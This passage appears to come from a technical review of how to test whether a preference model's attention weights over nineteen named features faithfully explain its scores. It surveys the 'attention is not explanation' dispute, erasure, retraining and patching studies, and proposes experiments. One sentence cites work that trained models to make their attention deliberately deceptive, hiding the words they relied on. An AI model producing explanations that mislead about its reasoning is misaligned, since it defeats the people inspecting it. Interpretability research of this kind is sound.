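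Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation. The fourth, TopK, which SARM uses, recovered 43% of the features, and nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. Movva and colleagues use a variant of two of the weaker designs, but with 32 features instead of thousands, so the result may not apply to their work.

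### Checks for a labelled feature

A predictor's label needs testing on text that people wrote. Testing verbosity takes no annotators, since a program can count the characters in each comment and compare the count with the predictor's rating. For stimulation, security and power, Li and colleagues already have human ratings of 100 pairs for each feature from r/AskHistorians. They compared those ratings with votes, but could also use them to check whether the predictors agree with people. The predictors should match people about as often as the annotators agree with one another, which for a feature like security may be far below 98% of the time. The pairs should also include comments on different topics, to expose the kind of offset in the gardening and funeral example.

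A predictor can still agree with people because it tracks a related feature, so each one should also be tested on the rewrites made for the other eighteen features. An empathy predictor should be right on nearly all of the empathy pairs and close to 50% of the formality pairs, where neither version should be consistently more empathetic. If it picks out the more polite version almost as reliably as the more empathetic one, the two labels are close to interchangeable. Li and colleagues have the rewrites needed to calculate all 361 accuracies, one for each predictor on each feature's rewrites. Where a rewrite changes more than the intended feature, RATE can partly correct for this by using the predictor's rating in place of the reward, much as Reber and colleagues did with the sentiment classifier. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

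A third check looks for properties unrelated to the label. Researchers can train a simple classifier (a probe) to predict a comment's topic, length or forum from the hidden state for empathy. The probe will probably succeed, because the hidden state contains 3,200 numbers taken from a language model, but this shows only that the information is there. The feature's value is more informative. PrefPalette computes this single number by projecting the hidden state onto its scoring vector. If the value follows length or topic more closely than it follows human ratings of empathy, the weight on "empathy" is mostly a weight on something else.

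## Tests that change the weights: the dispute over attention as explanation

Even if every feature matches its label, a preference model's scores may not depend much on the weights it gives the features. An experimenter can check this by replacing the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed and seeing whether the score changes. The dispute over what such tests prove is mostly about models that weight the words of a text, so the findings apply only partly to PrefPalette, which weights nineteen features.

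### The case against attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) began the dispute with experiments on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. The classification tasks included judging film reviews, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, and determining from a hospital discharge summary whether a patient had diabetes.

Their main model reads a text with a BiLSTM, a network that passes information along the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. The model weights these hidden states, mainly with the same kind of attention formula as PrefPalette's, and makes a prediction from their weighted sum.

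Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, words with large weights should also matter by other measures, and they used two, the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient measures how quickly the output changes with a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They compared the ranking of words by attention weight with the ranking by each measure, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a tau of 0 means they agree on half.

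The table gives the average tau for five tasks. For classification, it covers one of the two classes, and the results for the other were broadly similar.

| Task | BiLSTM: weights and gradients | BiLSTM: weights and leave-one-out | Averaging model: weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews, full length | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
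| Diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

In the BiLSTM, the attention weights agreed only weakly with either gradients or leave-one-out results. Those two measures generally agreed better with each other, by more than 0.2 on average, so noise in them is unlikely to fully explain the weak agreement.

The last column comes from a simpler model, in which each word's hidden state depends on that word alone. This model's weights agreed much better with the gradients than the BiLSTM's did. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's weights agree less because its hidden state for one word can contain information from every other word. A large weight on that state is then not necessarily a large weight on the word.

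"Attention is not Explanation" also changed the weights directly, shuffling them among the words of each text a hundred times and recording the median change in the prediction. In one negative film review, the model's weights highlighted the word "waste", but shuffling them changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. Across the tasks, the predictions for many texts with one dominant weight changed almost as little.

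Finally, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without changing the predicted probability by more than 0.01 (or 0.05 in question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. Going from a 90/10 split between two words to a 10/90 split gives 0.37. The search often found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

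The diabetes task was a partial exception. For patients whom the model classified as diabetic, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction considerably, and it was harder to find very different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that reliably indicate diabetes. So the BiLSTM's weights could affect its prediction when the evidence was concentrated in a few words.

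### Weights that a model would actually produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that this search gives the experimenter too much freedom. The attention layer learned its weights together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights and chose new ones separately for each text. The full-length film reviews average 179 words, and the model combines the words' hidden states into a single number. With so many weights to adjust, an experimenter can easily find another set that gives the same number. Finding one doesn't show that any trained model would produce those weights for that text, let alone suitable weights for every other text. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention layer itself.

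Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models that had to give every word the same weight and comparing them with ordinary ones. The F1 score in the table combines the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
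| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews, full length | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned weights added less than 0.01 on the last three tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the last two from their later tests, because a task where the model doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains predictions. Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations for text classification came from one of the dropped tasks, which was classifying texts as being about baseball or hockey.

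They also trained eight models with different random starting values. On the diabetes task, the weights for patients without the diagnosis varied considerably between these runs, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

For a fairer version of the search, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while using different weights. It minimised

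difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights

where a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. This adversary has one set of parameters for all texts, so it can't choose convenient weights for each text separately.

It still worked surprisingly well. On all four remaining tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an adversary whose weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.41 to 0.51 and whose F1 score was within 0.01 of the original's. That is a bigger change than going from a 90/10 split of attention between two words to a 10/90 split. On full-length film reviews, one adversary reached a divergence of 0.62 with an F1 score of 0.905, slightly above the original's. On the diabetes task, a similar divergence lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that these results support the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, although choosing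 weights separately for each text greatly exaggerates how easy it is.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, think even this test is hard to interpret. The adversary has to reproduce the first model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which may push it towards the same patterns and similar weights. If its weights do differ, the difference doesn't show whether they are misleading or just another good explanation. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, deliberately made attention deceptive by training models to put little of it on words they still relied on.

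Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test checks whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They used fixed attention weights to train a simple classifier that processes each word separately, then measured its F1 score.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Film reviews, sentences | Film reviews, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
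| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked better than those the simple classifier learned for itself. On film reviews, the adversary's weights were much worse than equal weights. This is good evidence that ordinary training gives higher weights to informative words.

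The simple classifier's poor performance with the adversary's weights is weaker evidence that attention weights are faithful. An adversary can put its weight on "was" because the BiLSTM's hidden state there may contain information from the whole review. The simple classifier sees only the word "was", so it does badly with those weights. Its failure shows that the adversary's weights don't identify informative words, but those weights could still matter a great deal to the adversary's own prediction.

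### Whether an explanation has to be unique

The central disagreement is about what to conclude when different weights give the same prediction. Jain and Wallace argue that if weights emphasising "was" give the same prediction as weights emphasising "waste", a reader shouldn't conclude that the model made its prediction because of "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention is one explanation among several, and that the existence of another doesn't make it false.

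Suppose someone travels from London to Edinburgh through York, but could also have got there through Carlisle. It is true that she went through York, but it would be misleading to say that she reached Edinburgh because she went that way.

Suppose PrefPalette gave verbosity a weight of 0.6 on some comment. Finding other weights that produce the same score is evidence against the claim that the score depended on that weight, but not against the claim that the model assigned it. The evidence is stronger if such weights are common. An adversarial search looks for exceptions, so it can find some even when most changes to the weights would change the score. The median result of randomly shuffling the weights is better evidence of what usually happens.

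Tutek and Šnajder also regard sensitivity to the weights as good for interpretability, because if only a few sets of weights lead to a prediction, there are fewer competing explanations. They therefore propose training methods that keep each word's hidden state closer to the word itself, for example by penalising the distance between them. They report that these methods make attention more credible as a faithful explanation.

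Naim and Asher point out that redundancy in the text can also produce several workable sets of weights. A film review may contain three passages that each justify a positive verdict, and a model could emphasise any of them. Similarly, a supportive reply's politeness, empathy or benevolence might each be enough evidence for PrefPalette. A profile that ranked empathy first would then be one of several descriptions of the same preference.

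Their main defence is efficient attention, their method of removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They applied it to weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries and argue that what remains is nearly the same as for the original weights. If so, the apparent alternatives would be the same explanation, differing only in the part that has no effect.

This argument is incomplete because efficient attention is unique only for a given weighted sum of given hidden states, and different sums can still lead to the same final score. The adversary is also a separately trained model with its own hidden states, so its efficient attention need not match the original's. On one distance measure in the paper's appendix, where 0 means identical, the two sets of efficient weights were between 0.15 and 0.70 apart.

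Naim and Asher also subtracted each weight from one and found that predictions changed much more than with the adversarial weights. This shows that the predictions depend at least partly on the weights. But without rescaling, the new weights for a hundred-word text add up to 99 instead of 1, so part of the change could come from their total size rather than their distribution among the words.

Kadem and Zheng say Wiegreffe and Pinter resolved the dispute by distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones. That distinction does explain why the two sides could both be partly right. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn that their adversarial models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

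### Whether anyone can change only the weights

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, make a more basic objection. They start from the interventionist account in philosophy, on which a causal explanation describes how an effect would change if someone intervened on its cause. The intervention must be surgical, meaning that it must not affect the outcome by another route. They conclude that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations, although other kinds of explanation remain possible. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises the reason, which is that nobody can intervene on attention while keeping all other variables the same.

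Taken literally, this seems too strong. A programmer can overwrite the weights without changing the hidden states, as Jain and Wallace did. The weighted sum and the prediction then change, but those changes are effects of the intervention, not separate influences on the outcome.

Two practical difficulties remain. Because the weights add up to one, an experiment tests a whole set of weights rather than one weight alone. And the hidden states normally help to determine the weights, so overwriting the weights can create a combination of states and weights that never occurred in training. Madsen and colleagues' validity condition addresses this second problem.

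A test that changes the attention weights can show how the score depends on them for a given set of hidden states, but not how the score would change if the reply were longer.

### Changing attention in language models

Two experiments from 2026 changed attention directly in newer kinds of model. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether small language models would make better use of earlier text if they attended more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. They added a constant to the raw attention scores of these tokens in every layer, before the softmax.

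At the strongest setting, the average attention on these items rose by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. A three-billion-parameter Llama model got worse, but that result is based on only two runs.

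Adding a comma to the text had a different effect from increasing attention to the commas already there. At a distance of 80 tokens (words or pieces of words), extra commas at likely clause boundaries reduced the probability that GPT-2 gave to the target word by 0.007, while the same number of random words reduced it by 0.029. The random words went in different places from the commas, so the comparison isn't exact. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these items matter because of what the model stores in their hidden states, not because of how much attention they receive.

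The null results are suggestive but not decisive. The average attention on an item rose by less than 0.3 percentage points, for example from 1.13% to 1.31% in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, but the question was mainly about longer distances.

*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports a more positive result for models that answer questions about images. Some of these models carry out intermediate "latent" steps before answering. The researchers took questions that these steps had helped a model answer, removed the steps, and changed only how the model distributed its attention over the image when it answered, keeping the total attention on the image the same. They compared the distribution from the latent steps with an equally concentrated one over random places, and found that the distribution affected the answers. But even an ideal,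 "oracle" distribution recovered only 49% to 60% of the correct answers that the latent steps had added.

Whether changing the attention weights affects the output varies from model to model. *The elephant in the interpretability room* describes the same variation in older systems, where making the weights equal substantially harms machine translation but making them random barely affects text classification.

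### What carries over to nineteen features

PrefPalette resembles Jain and Wallace's averaging model in that each hidden state comes from its own predictor, so information about sarcasm can't pass from the sarcasm predictor to the verbosity predictor. But each predictor takes the whole comment as input, so its hidden state can still carry information about other features, much as the BiLSTM's hidden state for "was" can carry information about "waste". The better results for averaging models are therefore encouraging for PrefPalette only to the extent that the predictors' hidden states represent their own features and little else.

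Many sets of nineteen weights can produce the same score, so finding another set for a single comment would prove almost nothing about PrefPalette. A model trained to predict votes equally well, but with a profile for every community that differs from PrefPalette's, would be much stronger evidence.

Equal weights are the most important baseline, and Li and colleagues' published accuracy figures limit how much learned weights could improve on it. The features raise PrefPalette's accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. A version trained with equal weights could learn to ignore the features by setting γ to zero, so learned weights can't add much more than that. A benefit much smaller than 1.2 points would be hard to distinguish from variation between training runs.

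Naim and Asher argue that the effective part of attention is often fairly uniform, which is another possible reason text classifiers can do well with equal weights instead of learned ones. This defends attention against one criticism but doesn't help anyone interpret a profile. If PrefPalette behaved the same way, the peaks that distinguish one community from another would mostly have no effect.

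### Replacing a group's profile

A group profile is an average, so the first step should be to replace each comment's attention weights with its own community's average weights. If accuracy falls sharply, the model depends on variation that the profile leaves out, and the profile is a poor summary of how the model predicts votes. If accuracy changes little, the experimenter can then test the profile by substituting other profiles.

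The table shows an invented comparison on r/AskHistorians with three features and γ set to 1. The feature differences (reply A minus reply B) are 1 for verbosity, −1 for sarcasm and −0.5 for empathy.

| Weights | Verbosity | Sarcasm | Empathy | Gap from features | Gap if content adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The community's own | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.83 |
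| Another community's | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

If the content favours neither reply, both replacements change the model's choice from A to B. If the content favours A by 1, the model still chooses A after either replacement, and only the predicted probability of A changes, from 79% to 70% or 62%. The experimenter should therefore record the probabilities as well as the choices, because a strong content path could otherwise hide a real effect of the weights.

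**Equal weights** test whether the model needs unequal weights. If the predictions stay about as good, the weight profile has no demonstrated role in them, even if it looks sensible. If they get clearly worse, unequal weights matter, but a single set might still work for every community.

**Shuffled weights** test whether it matters which feature gets which weight. The experimenter randomly reassigns the profile's nineteen weights among the features, uses the same assignment for all of the community's comments, and repeats this many times. The weights stay as concentrated as before. If predictions barely change, "verbosity comes first" doesn't show what drives the model's scores. But shuffling a nearly uniform profile hardly changes the weights, so a null result is informative only if they differ substantially. If predictions get worse with shuffled weights but not with equal ones, emphasising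 the wrong features does harm, but emphasising the right ones has no measurable benefit.

The most direct test of whether a profile is specific to its group is to replace it with another community's. If the model predicts r/AskHistorians preferences just as well with the profile of r/RoastMe, the difference between the two profiles has no visible effect on its predictions. If it predicts them less well, the experimenter should check that the borrowed profile isn't simply less concentrated, for example by comparing it with shuffled versions of the original. With 45 communities there are 1,980 possible swaps, which would take little compute because the hidden states stay the same. If the profiles are group-specific, each community should on average do best with its own weights.

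The difference between two communities' profiles should be judged against the variation that retraining alone produces. If two training runs give r/AskHistorians profiles that differ from each other as much as they differ from r/RoastMe's, a comparison between the communities means little.

The swap also requires that a weight mean the same thing for both communities. In one pooled model, every community shares the same predictors and scoring vector, so the experimenter can exchange profiles directly. In separately trained models, a weight of 0.2 on verbosity may multiply much larger values in one model than in the other. Any loss of accuracy could then come from the mismatch in scale rather than a difference in preferences.

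Published experiments have tried parts of this. In their feature experiments, Li and colleagues removed features instead of changing their weights. Wang, Mu and colleagues changed the weights on a preference model's scoring heads, and *Beyond Visual Memory* moved attention from one stage of a model to another. None of these experiments gives one group's profile to another group.

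## Tests that remove or alter the features

An experimenter can also remove or alter a feature and measure how the score changes, whereas swapping one community's profile for another's leaves all nineteen features in place. If a profile explains the scores, removing a feature with a large weight should usually change the score more than removing one with a small weight.

PrefPalette adds the weighted features to the content at its last step, so an experimenter can sometimes calculate the effect of removing a feature without running the test. Dropping one feature's term while keeping everything else the same changes the score gap by exactly that feature's contribution. The experimenter learns something new only if the rest of the model can change too. This happens when the experimenter rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, retrains the network without the feature, or edits the text,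 which also changes the content path.

### Erasing features until the choice changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items at the attention layer of text classifiers. They set an item's weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to one, and ran the rest of the model again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in training. Some of their models weight whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text, so they are more like PrefPalette than models that weight hundreds of words are.

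Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the model's decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that texts often repeat the same evidence, so that, for example, any one of a few sentences can show that a question is about sport.

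Serrano and Smith removed items one after another, from the largest attention weight down, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Finding the smallest set that changes it would mean trying every combination, which takes too long for most texts, so they compared attention with other rankings. Ranking items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often worked better. In ten of the sixteen models whose hidden states combine information from several words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the texts. Attention often did better than a random order, and they call it a noisy predictor of importance.

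PrefPalette has only nineteen features, so an experimenter could easily find the smallest decisive set exactly by testing all 524,287 non-empty combinations. Each test means recomputing a short weighted sum.

The earlier example with three features shows how the procedure works. Both replies have the same weights, γ is 1, and the model prefers reply B by 0.24.

| Feature removed | Its weight | Its contribution | Gap in favour of A after removal |
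|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −0.24 |
| Verbosity | 0.6 | 0.06 | −0.75 |
| Sarcasm | 0.3 | −0.60 | 0.51 |
| Empathy | 0.1 | 0.30 | −0.60 |

Removing sarcasm alone changes the choice to A. An experimenter who removes features in order of attention weight removes verbosity first, sees no change, and needs a second step.

Removing verbosity moves the gap by 0.51, although its contribution is only 0.06, because the rescaling shifts its weight onto sarcasm and empathy. For two replies with the same weights, the general formula is

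gap before − gap after = α_i / (1 − α_i) × (d_i − gap before)

where d_i is the difference between the replies' values for feature i. The first factor is 1.5 for a weight of 0.6 and about 0.05 for a weight of 0.05. Features with large weights therefore tend to have large erasure effects whatever their values are, and part of any correlation between weights and erasure effects is built into the method. A heavily weighted feature can still have no effect at all, if its difference in value equals the weighted average of all the differences.

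### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, measure how much a model relies on a rationale, the part of a text that supposedly supports its answer. With m as the probability that the model gives to its original answer, the two scores are

comprehensiveness = m(whole text) − m(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = m(whole text) − m(rationale alone)

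A high comprehensiveness score means the model relied on the rationale, and a low sufficiency score means the rationale was enough on its own. Attention weights don't separate the rationale from the rest, so Liu and colleagues average each score over the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of items. For nineteen features, that is roughly the top one, two, four and ten.

The scores can be misleading for a model that can also predict preferences without its features. Suppose PrefPalette gives reply A an 80% chance with all its features and 78% with none. Almost any set of features will look sufficient, because the content alone gets within two points of the full model. The experimenter should report the effect of removing all nineteen features alongside the other scores, so that readers can see how much the prediction depends on the features.

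The two scores together are useful for finding duplicates. If all nineteen features raise A's chance from 55% to 80%, and the top two alone raise it to 78%, those two are nearly sufficient. If removing them lowers the chance only to 76%, the other seventeen contain almost the same information.

### Inputs the model never saw

All of these scores assume that the output after a removal reflects the missing information. It may instead reflect an unfamiliar input, which the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues guards against. For example, a review with its most important words cut out is often ungrammatical. Replacing a word with a row of zeros or a random word also makes the input unfamiliar. The language model used by Madsen and colleagues learns by filling in masked words, so its training includes many inputs in which a mask marks missing information.

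PrefPalette's dropout schedule removes either all the features or none, so the model is never trained to score comments with only eighteen of them. Dropping individual features at random during training could fix this.

Replacing a feature's hidden state with zeros also wouldn't remove the feature completely. The attention network computes a raw score from the content and its learned constants as well as from the hidden state, so it can still give the zeros a large weight. That weight adds nothing to the score but reduces the weights of the other eighteen features. To remove the feature completely, the experimenter has to remove it before the softmax.

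### Removing features and training again

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to train a new model on data that lack the feature. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this procedure as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The experimenter ranks the inputs by their supposed importance, removes the top fraction from the data, trains a new model and measures its accuracy, repeating the training five times for each ranking and fraction. If accuracy falls, the removed inputs carried information that the remaining inputs could not supply.

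One check used artificial data in which the informative inputs were known. Accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and the removals reached the informative ones. This is the desired result, because the earlier removals took away only uninformative inputs.

Real data are harder to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applies the procedure to small photographs. For three well-known ways of ranking pixels, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Either those rankings put unimportant pixels first, or the remaining pixels contained the same information. Removing pixels in the order given by other rankings lowered accuracy sooner, which suggests the first explanation. But smoothing one method's map of important pixels also improved its result, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*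 (2023) reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. This particular bias probably doesn't apply to nineteen named features, which have no neighbouring pixels to blur.

A more serious problem is that retraining produces a different model. If PrefPalette relies heavily on politeness, a model retrained after Li and colleagues removed that feature might learn to use supportiveness instead and predict votes just as well. Politeness would then appear unimportant in the test, even though the original model's scores depended on it. Retraining measures whether a feature is replaceable, which depends as much on the data and training method as on any one model.

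Removing features can also add information. If the experimenter removes the most heavily weighted feature from each comment, the missing feature varies between comments, and the new model can learn from which one is missing. Removing the same feature from every comment avoids this.

### Redundancy in PrefPalette

Li and colleagues' experiment with parts of the feature list, described earlier, was a coarse version of this test. Average accuracy was 83.7% with no features, 84.5% with style features only, 84.4% with Schwartz values only and 84.9% with both. The table uses such figures to show how much accuracy fell when each half of the list was removed. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

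| Community | Points lost without style features | Points lost without Schwartz values | Points lost without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/humor | 2.8 | −0.4 | 4.1 |
| r/TooAfraidToAsk | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| r/unpopularopinion | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| r/Conservative | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| r/destiny2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

On r/Conservative, removing either half of the features alone causes no loss, but removing both causes a loss of 0.9 points. Someone who removed only one half at a time would conclude that neither matters there. The pattern is almost the same on r/unpopularopinion. On average, the separate losses add up to 0.9 points and the joint loss is 1.2, so testing each half alone misses some of what the features contribute.

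That average difference is small enough to be noise, and the r/Conservative result may also be partly due to chance. But redundancy should be a bigger problem in tests of single features than in tests of half the list, because overlapping features such as politeness and supportiveness can substitute for each other.

One remedy is to measure each part's contribution twice, once by adding it to a model that has none of the parts and once by removing it from the full model, and then average the results. The style features add 0.8 points to a model that has neither group of features and 0.5 points to one that already has the Schwartz values, an average of 0.65. The Schwartz values add 0.7 and 0.4, an average of 0.55. The two averages sum to the full 1.2 points. This is the simplest case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint gain by averaging each part's contribution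 over every order in which the parts could be added. Nineteen features form 524,288 possible sets, too many to retrain a model for each, but evaluating them all in one trained model takes little compute, provided that it was trained on examples with features missing.

### Whether a feature pushes the expected way

The tests so far measure how much a feature matters. Liu and colleagues' violation test, described earlier, checks the direction. For the item x* with the largest weight, it computes

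ΔC = confidence with x* − confidence without x*

An explanation fails if its weight on x* and ΔC have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so attention fails whenever ΔC is negative. A randomly chosen item would probably support the prediction more often than not, because the prediction combines the effects of all the items. Attention's failure rates of 28% to 40% are therefore poor.

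Liu and colleagues also compared their test with comprehensiveness, sufficiency and rank correlations, and found that none of these detected the failures, because they measure only how much an item matters.

The test ignores the size of the change, so a shift of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5. Its result can also depend on how the experimenter removes the item. Suppose a reply has two features with weights of 0.5 and values of 1 and 3, for a score of 2. Dropping the first feature's term lowers the score to 1.5, which suggests that the feature helped, but if the remaining weight is then rescaled to 1, the score rises to 3, which suggests that it hurt. Liu and colleagues averaged over three methods: deleting the item, setting its weight to zero and replacing it with a mask. For PrefPalette, it would be more informative to report each method separately and to distrust any effect whose sign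 changes between them.

A group's profile doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, but people usually describe it as if it did. Saying that r/MaliciousCompliance "values sarcasm", for example, implies that a more sarcastic version of a comment should score higher there. An experimenter can test this by counting how often the more sarcastic version scores lower.

### Swapping activity between replies

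Activation patching replaces part of a model's activity instead of deleting it. The experimenter runs the model on a preferred reply and a rejected one, then copies one component's activity from the rejected run into the preferred run and measures how far the score falls. This tests whether the component was necessary for the higher score. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the component is enough to raise the rejected reply's score.

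The model produced the replacement activity for a real reply, but its combination with the rest of the model's activity may still be unusual. The *reward-lens* library includes a check that flags patched activity far from what is usual for the model.

In PrefPalette, an experimenter could replace one reply's verbosity hidden state with the other's. If the weights are held fixed, the result can again be calculated with simple arithmetic. If the attention network recomputes them, all nineteen weights can change. The difference between the two results shows how much of verbosity's effect comes from shifts in attention.

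*reward-lens* (April 2026) compares patching with attribution, which here means each component's direct contribution to the score. It covers two reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward, the second of which produces a single score. Each model has 64 components, two in each of its 32 layers. The table gives the rank correlation across these components between the size of the attribution and the size of the patching effect.

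| Category of the pair | Skywork | p | ArmoRM | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | 0.075 | 0.556 |
| Mean | −0.256 | – | −0.027 | – |

None of these correlations is clearly positive, as they would be if attribution predicted the effect of an intervention. On the helpfulness pair, the largest attribution in Skywork was 5.60, for the feed-forward step of the last layer, but patching that step had almost no effect. The largest patching effect was 30.31, for the feed-forward step of the first layer.

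The paper attributes the large effects in the first layer and the near-zero effect at the last step to redundancy, since other paths can compensate for a change late in the network but nothing can make up for damage near the start. Redundancy can't fully explain the result at the last step, because only a normalisation and the final scoring follow it. The near-zero effect more likely means that the step's output was similar for both replies, or that the swap missed the position from which the model reads its score. The large effects in the first layer are also hard to interpret, because replacing the early activity for one text with that for another may just scramble the words.

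The evidence is also thin, because the paper has a single author and each correlation comes from one pair of replies. The p-values describe the correlation across the 64 components for that pair, so they don't indicate whether another pair would give a similar result.

The most important difference is where the contributions enter the model. *reward-lens* tests contributions from layers, most of which have further layers after them. PrefPalette's features enter at the end, where removing a term changes the score by exactly that term's contribution. The *reward-lens* result is a good reason to check attributions by intervention in general, but it is weak evidence about attention weights over named features.

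Another experiment in the paper shifts the hidden state along directions that represent concepts such as verbosity or hedging, and measures how fast the reward changes. In Skywork, a unit shift towards verbosity raised the reward by 0.911. For all six concepts, the rate of change was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the direction's alignment with the scoring vector, so the intervention added little information beyond the alignment itself. One would expect this from an intervention near the end of a model, if little besides the final linear step followed it.

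### Stable weights with different results on two tasks

Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, tested attention in a system that detects fake voices, both synthetic speech and replayed recordings of real speech. The system combines WavLM, a large speech network, with 152 handcrafted measurements, such as irregularities in vocal cord vibration.

The handcrafted cues form six groups and serve as the queries. Each group has its own attention weights over thirteen layers of WavLM, so the weights apply to the layers, but in PrefPalette they apply to the named features.

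Won removed one layer at a time from the attention path and measured the rise in the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false alarms and missed fakes are equally common. For replayed speech, removing layers with more attention tended to raise the error rate more, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is no evidence of a relationship. Both figures are imprecise because there are only thirteen layers, and a 95% interval around 0.62 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

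The attention weights were nevertheless very stable. Won recomputed the average weights on 200 random resamplings of the recordings, and the results had an average rank correlation of 0.993 with one another. A weight can evidently be reproducible without indicating what the model depends on. But these results come from one model trained with one random seed, and retraining could change the weights.

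Removing the handcrafted measurements altogether raised the error rate for replayed speech from 2.00% to 2.76% but lowered it for synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. The drop is probably not an artefact of unfamiliar input, which normally makes a model worse. Won concludes that the attention explains decisions only where the model makes good use of the handcrafted branch. Two tasks are too few to establish that rule, but they show that testing faithfulness on pooled data can hide differences between tasks. PrefPalette's weights could likewise track the model's behaviour on r/humor, where the features add 4.1 points, but not on r/Conservative, where they add 0.9.

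### Testing a group profile

No published study applies these methods to the profile of a group. A proper test would start with several training runs that differ only in their random seeds. Madsen and colleagues point out that equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations of the same output, and Li and colleagues report how accuracy varies between seeds but not how the weights vary. Five runs would probably be enough to see whether verbosity ranks first on r/AskHistorians every time. Each run should drop individual features at random, so that the model learns to handle missing features. This would also avoid the 95 further runs needed to retrain without each of the nineteen features for five seeds.

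The experimenter then alters one feature at a time in every run, in two ways. The first is to remove the feature inside the model and rescale the other weights, which measures how much the score depends on that internal variable. The second is to rewrite the comment to have more or less of the feature, with another rewrite to cancel side effects, which measures how the score responds to the text. For each community and feature, the experimenter records the average size of the change in the score gap after removal and the average signed change in score after rewriting. Only the size can be compared with the attention weight, but the sign should be reported with it.

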